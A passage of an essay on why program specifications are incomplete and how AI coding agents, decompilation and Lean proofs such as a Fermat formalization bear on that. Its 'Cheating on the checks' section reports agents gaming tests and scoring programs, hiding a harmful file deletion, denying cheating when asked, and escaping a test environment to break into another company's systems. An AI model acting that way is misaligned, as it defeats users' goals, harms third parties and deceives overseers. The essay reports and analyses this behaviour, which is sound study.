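- whether to rearrange the stored list or only the copy on the screen

Ten decisions with two options each would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different programs, and every one of them would sort the list.

Some wrong choices do damage. Suppose the list is a spreadsheet with customers' names in one column and their phone numbers in the next. A program that sorts only the names meets the usual specification, because it produces the same names in ascending order, but it also gives most customers someone else's phone number. Few people who ask for a sorted list would think to forbid this.

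Adding "keep each row together" fixes the specification, which is easy once someone has thought of it. But no algorithm can determine from the request alone whether the requirements are now complete, because that depends on what the user wants, and the request only partly specifies that.

### Coding and deciding what to code

In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann expected much of programming to become clerical work. They divided programming into four stages. A mathematician would turn the problem into an algorithm. Someone with moderate mathematical training would then draw a diagram of the steps, translate each box into machine instructions, and assign places in memory. They thought the translation would be "a perfectly routine operation" for someone with some experience.

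*The Myth of the Coder* argues that the separate job of coder hardly existed. At a 1954 MIT conference, only 8 of more than 50 participants reported that their groups distinguished programmers, who planned, from coders, who translated the plans into code. The computing pioneer Grace Hopper popularized the distinction around that time while promoting programs that could do the coder's work.

Goldstine and von Neumann were right that the translation could become routine, since compilers now do it in seconds. But the translation starts from a complete plan, which someone has to produce.

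*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of programming into *accidental* ones, which come from the tools of the day, and *essential* ones, which belong to the software itself. High-level programming languages had removed many accidental difficulties. Brooks argued that the hardest essential difficulty was deciding precisely what to build. He wrote that clients "do not know what they want" and cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Even "make the new system work like our old one" is too simple, because clients never want exactly that.

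Brooks predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Removing all the accidental difficulties would produce a tenfold gain only if they took up at least nine tenths of the work. If the essential part takes a quarter of the time, better tools can make the project at most four times as fast.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats the essential part as fixed. Brooks counted design and testing as essential too, and a machine can help with both. He also recommended building quick prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted. A machine that produces a prototype in minutes shortens this work as well.

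*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that because the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". An earlier version of the paper describes the purpose of a program as "an informal, often unstated, criterion".

The specification of a small algorithm can stay the same for centuries, but De Millo and colleagues observed that the specifications of real systems change daily or hourly and are often about as long as the systems themselves. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which required more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for traveling uphill and downhill.

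People sometimes give up requirements that seemed fixed, though. Brooks recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s companies refused to buy ready-made payroll programs because their rules were too specialized. By the 1980s computers had become so cheap that a custom program was hard to justify, and companies changed their payroll procedures to suit the software.

### Knowledge that programmers do not write down

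Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers cannot write down some of what they know. He called this knowledge the *theory* of a program. Someone who has it can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part, and change the program sensibly when the world changes.

In one of Naur's examples, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger language. The original group gave them the full program text, the documentation and personal advice. In several major cases the second group still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, although the documentation discussed at length the features they should have used. The original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had modified the compiler without this advice,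 the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

To change a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can express such similarities as rules, just as nobody can for similarities between faces, tunes or tastes of wine. He concluded that for the main activity of programming "there can be no right method", and that nobody could recover a program's theory from its documentation alone.

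The comparison with faces no longer supports the argument, because computers now recognize faces well even though people still cannot write down rules for doing so. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, makes the same point about programs that distinguish cats from dogs or beat people at chess. Anyone can train a neural network to do these things, but nobody can explain how it does them by looking at its numbers. So a program may be able to do what programmers do even if they cannot state their rules.

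Naur's examples are also weak evidence for an impossibility. In the compiler example, one group did not get enough from the documentation, but another group, or a machine, might have got more. Naur's complaint that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments is fair, but it also applies to the alternative.

### How coding agents work

A *coding agent* is an AI model that can read and edit files, run programs and use the results. It usually works in a cycle:

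1. Read the request and the relevant files.
2. Propose a program, or a change to one.
3. Run the available checks, such as a compiler, a set of tests or a proof checker.
4. If a check fails, use the error message to revise the program, and run the checks again.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes many such cycles from August 2026, when a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem. In one, Lean rejected a file with the message "Ambiguous term" at several lines. The agent worked out that Lean's mathematical library uses the name Gamma for both a function and a family of groups, and decided to write out the full name of the one it meant.

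The cycle resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, except that a language model proposes the programs and the checks are usually weaker. Most software projects have only a finite list of tests, not a verifier that covers every input.

Suppose the tests for the customer list use the names Adams, Baker and Chen. A program that compares letters by their standard computer codes passes, but it puts "de Souza" after "Zhang" because the capital letters A to Z have lower codes than the lowercase letters. A test that included both names would catch this mistake, but no finite list of tests catches every mistake.

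If the agent writes the tests, they may reflect its misunderstanding of the task. An agent that assumes "by name" means by first name will write tests that check whether first names are in order. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that comparing a program with its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. They added that in practice, programmers who find a mismatch change whichever one seems wrong, so the two soon stop being independent. The same thing happens when an agent can edit both the program and the tests.

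An agent can also ask the user for information that was not in the request, so theorems about what an algorithm can do with the request alone don't apply to the conversation. If 1,024 interpretations are possible and each answer rules out half of those left, ten questions are enough to find the right one. But few people would answer ten questions about a simple task such as sorting a list, so a good agent has to guess the obvious answers and ask only about the others. If the user doesn't know the answer, the agent can produce two versions and let the user choose, which is Brooks's prototyping with very little work.

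### When a finished program replaces the specification

For some tasks, a complete description already exists. Companies sell video games as machine instructions, without the readable *source code* that the programmers wrote. *Decompilation* reconstructs this source code from the instructions. Volunteer teams used to spend years decompiling a single game. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decompilation was historically "brutally difficult" and is now trivial for AI.

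Many hobbyists aim for a *matching decompilation*, which is source code that compiles to exactly the same instructions as the original game. A computer can check for a match by compiling the new code and comparing the result with the original byte by byte. If every byte is the same, the two programs behave identically on every input, a guarantee that tests do not give. Rice's theorem does not rule out this check, because it compares the programs' instructions rather than what they compute. An agent can also work on one small part of the game at a time and find out at once whether that part matches. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) cites the automatic check as a reason this work suits AI agents.

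The check covers only the instructions. Compiling removes most names and all comments, so unreadable source code may match as well as clear code. If someone adapts the game to a different kind of processor, the instructions have to change, so comparing them no longer works, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two different programs always behave alike.

These projects are also some evidence against Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program without its original programmers. A match restores only the text of a program, but people then modify it. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that AI has made it much easier to move games to new machines. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, hobbyists can use decompiled code to add widescreen display or smoother motion. Naur might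 expect such changes to ruin the code's structure over the years, and it is too early to tell whether they will.

Even here, the exact goal of matching code did not include everything the volunteers wanted, because they also wanted to produce it together. The website decomp.dev tracked matching decompilations with progress bars, partly to motivate volunteers. In October 2026 its creator announced that the public index would close. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that it was closing because AI had "broken the community aspect".

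### Cheating on the checks

A check only approximates what the user wants, so an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the job. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, because developers train models by rewarding results that pass a check. For the customer list, an agent could read the expected output in the test file and write a program that just prints it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. These rates come from the tracker and from InternetUA's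 *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent was asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

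The small differences in the table may not mean much. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and in no others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% must involve at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. Google's two models are almost 55 points apart, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating a great deal. But the rates depend on how much opportunity the scenarios give to cheat, so they do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. An agent that tries honestly and fails also counts as not cheating.

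Other tests have been less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had given cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs will eventually be caught if people test it often enough.

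### Programs with proofs

An agent can also write a program and a formal proof that the program meets its specification. A proof about sorting would cover every possible list, including lists that no test contains, so the agent could not cheat by using a table of expected answers.

De Millo and colleagues thought automatic verification would never work for real software. They predicted that a programmer who fed a 300-line program into a verifier would never get back the message "VERIFIED", because complex human products always contain mistakes. If the message did appear, it would come with a 20,000-line proof that nobody would read. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, restated it and used it. A note on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply from later in 1979, credits their paper with excellent observations but says it attacks a view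 of verification that only the most naive supporters held.

The Fermat project is good evidence that machines can now produce very large proofs. It is also a programming result because a proof in Lean is a kind of program, and the statement it proves serves as the specification. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked largely on their own for eleven days and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,511 theorems that the final proof uses. People occasionally gave advice about priorities but wrote only the one-line statement of the goal.

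The project also shows how long software tasks can go wrong. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of the statements and their dependencies. In a smaller experiment, agents running on three consumer subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

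Nobody needs to read the whole Fermat proof to trust it. Prove2Me had checked the theorems separately, assuming the statements each proof relied on, so the team recompiled everything as a single project. Two programs then checked the result, one of them an independent version of Lean's checker. This largely answers the objection that a proof is worthless unless people read it.

Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has held up better. They doubted that a proof about a program would still work after someone changed a single line of the program. When the Fermat team moved to a newer version of Lean and its library, they had to change 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files and repair 5,672 of them individually, even though the theorem had not changed. Agents may be able to make such repairs easily. But when a payroll program's requirements change, someone also has to change the specification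 correctly.

### What a proof checker cannot check

A proof checker receives only a formal statement and a proof, so it cannot check whether the statement expresses what its writer meant.

Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that there are no positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Suppose that someone carelessly wrote this instead: "for all positive whole numbers x, y and z, there is an n greater than 2 for which xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ". This contains the same equation but is easy to prove. If x³ + y³ is not equal to z³, then n = 3 will do. If they are equal, z is larger than both x and y, so

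x⁴ + y⁴ < z·x³ + z·y³ = z·z³ = z⁴,

and n = 4 will do. Lean would accept a formal version of this argument, and it would be right to, but the argument has almost nothing to do with the problem that mathematicians worked on for 350 years.

To guard against this kind of mistake, the Fermat team fixed the goal in advance. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, which used only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The project also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem from the agents' version. These checks compare formal statements with each other, so someone still has to read at least one of the statements and confirm that it expresses Fermat's claim.

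That is easy in this case because the statement is one line long and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof uses advanced concepts, such as modular curves, but readers do not have to check how the agents defined them, because the proof has to end with the line about whole numbers whatever the definitions are.

The definitions do matter to anyone who wants to use the intermediate results. The proof contains theorems named after Kenneth Ribet and Barry Mazur, but only in the restricted versions that it needs. Lean cannot detect when a theorem's name suggests a more general result than the one proved. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite these theorems as formal versions of the general ones.

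Agents usually reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and found several false ones. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, one agent objected to a statement that another had approved. The approving agent had assumed that two maps must be the same if multiplying them by a number r gives the same result. That assumption fails on a clock, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. In another case that day, a reviewer argued that a statement was true without computing an example, and another agent computed a counterexample.

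False statements of this kind waste time, but they cannot get into the finished proof, because Lean will not accept a proof of them. A true statement that is weaker than intended is harder to catch, because it can be proved. Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture was such a statement.

Fermat's Last Theorem has an unusually short statement for such a long proof. By contrast, a specification of the French railway's payroll program would have to include all 3,000 pay rates and the rules for applying them, and it might be nearly as hard to read as the program.

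### Inferring what the user wants

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Decompilation and formal proof are verifiable, so agents can use an automatic check to correct their work, and developers can use it to train better agents. No comparable check exists for a task like "make the website easier to use".

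The usual reply is that models increasingly infer what users want without being told. The Gray Swan results give this some support. A person who asks for more storage space does not normally add "but don't delete anything the other teams need", so an agent that avoids such shortcuts must consider more than the literal goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% suggests that models can do this reliably, at least in the situations Gray Swan tested. It is weaker evidence about matters of taste, where users may disagree and no tester can say which answer was right.

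When a request is vague, neither a person nor a machine can guarantee the right program from the request alone. Human programmers also have to guess or ask what is wanted, so the missing specification does not show that people can do something machines cannot.

Good guessing helps less on larger tasks. If an agent guesses each open decision correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten decisions about the customer list right about 60% of the time. At 99%, it will get them all right about 90% of the time, and many users would stop noticing that they had never given a specification. But with 3,000 decisions, one for each of the railway's pay rates, even an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would produce a completely correct program only about 5% of the time.

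Real decisions are not independent, and an agent can read a railway's rulebooks and old payslips, so it has much less to guess. It can also check the new program automatically by running it on last year's records and comparing the payments with the payslips, much as the original program provides a check for a game. But a railway that replaces its payroll program probably wants to change something, and last year's payslips do not show what that is.
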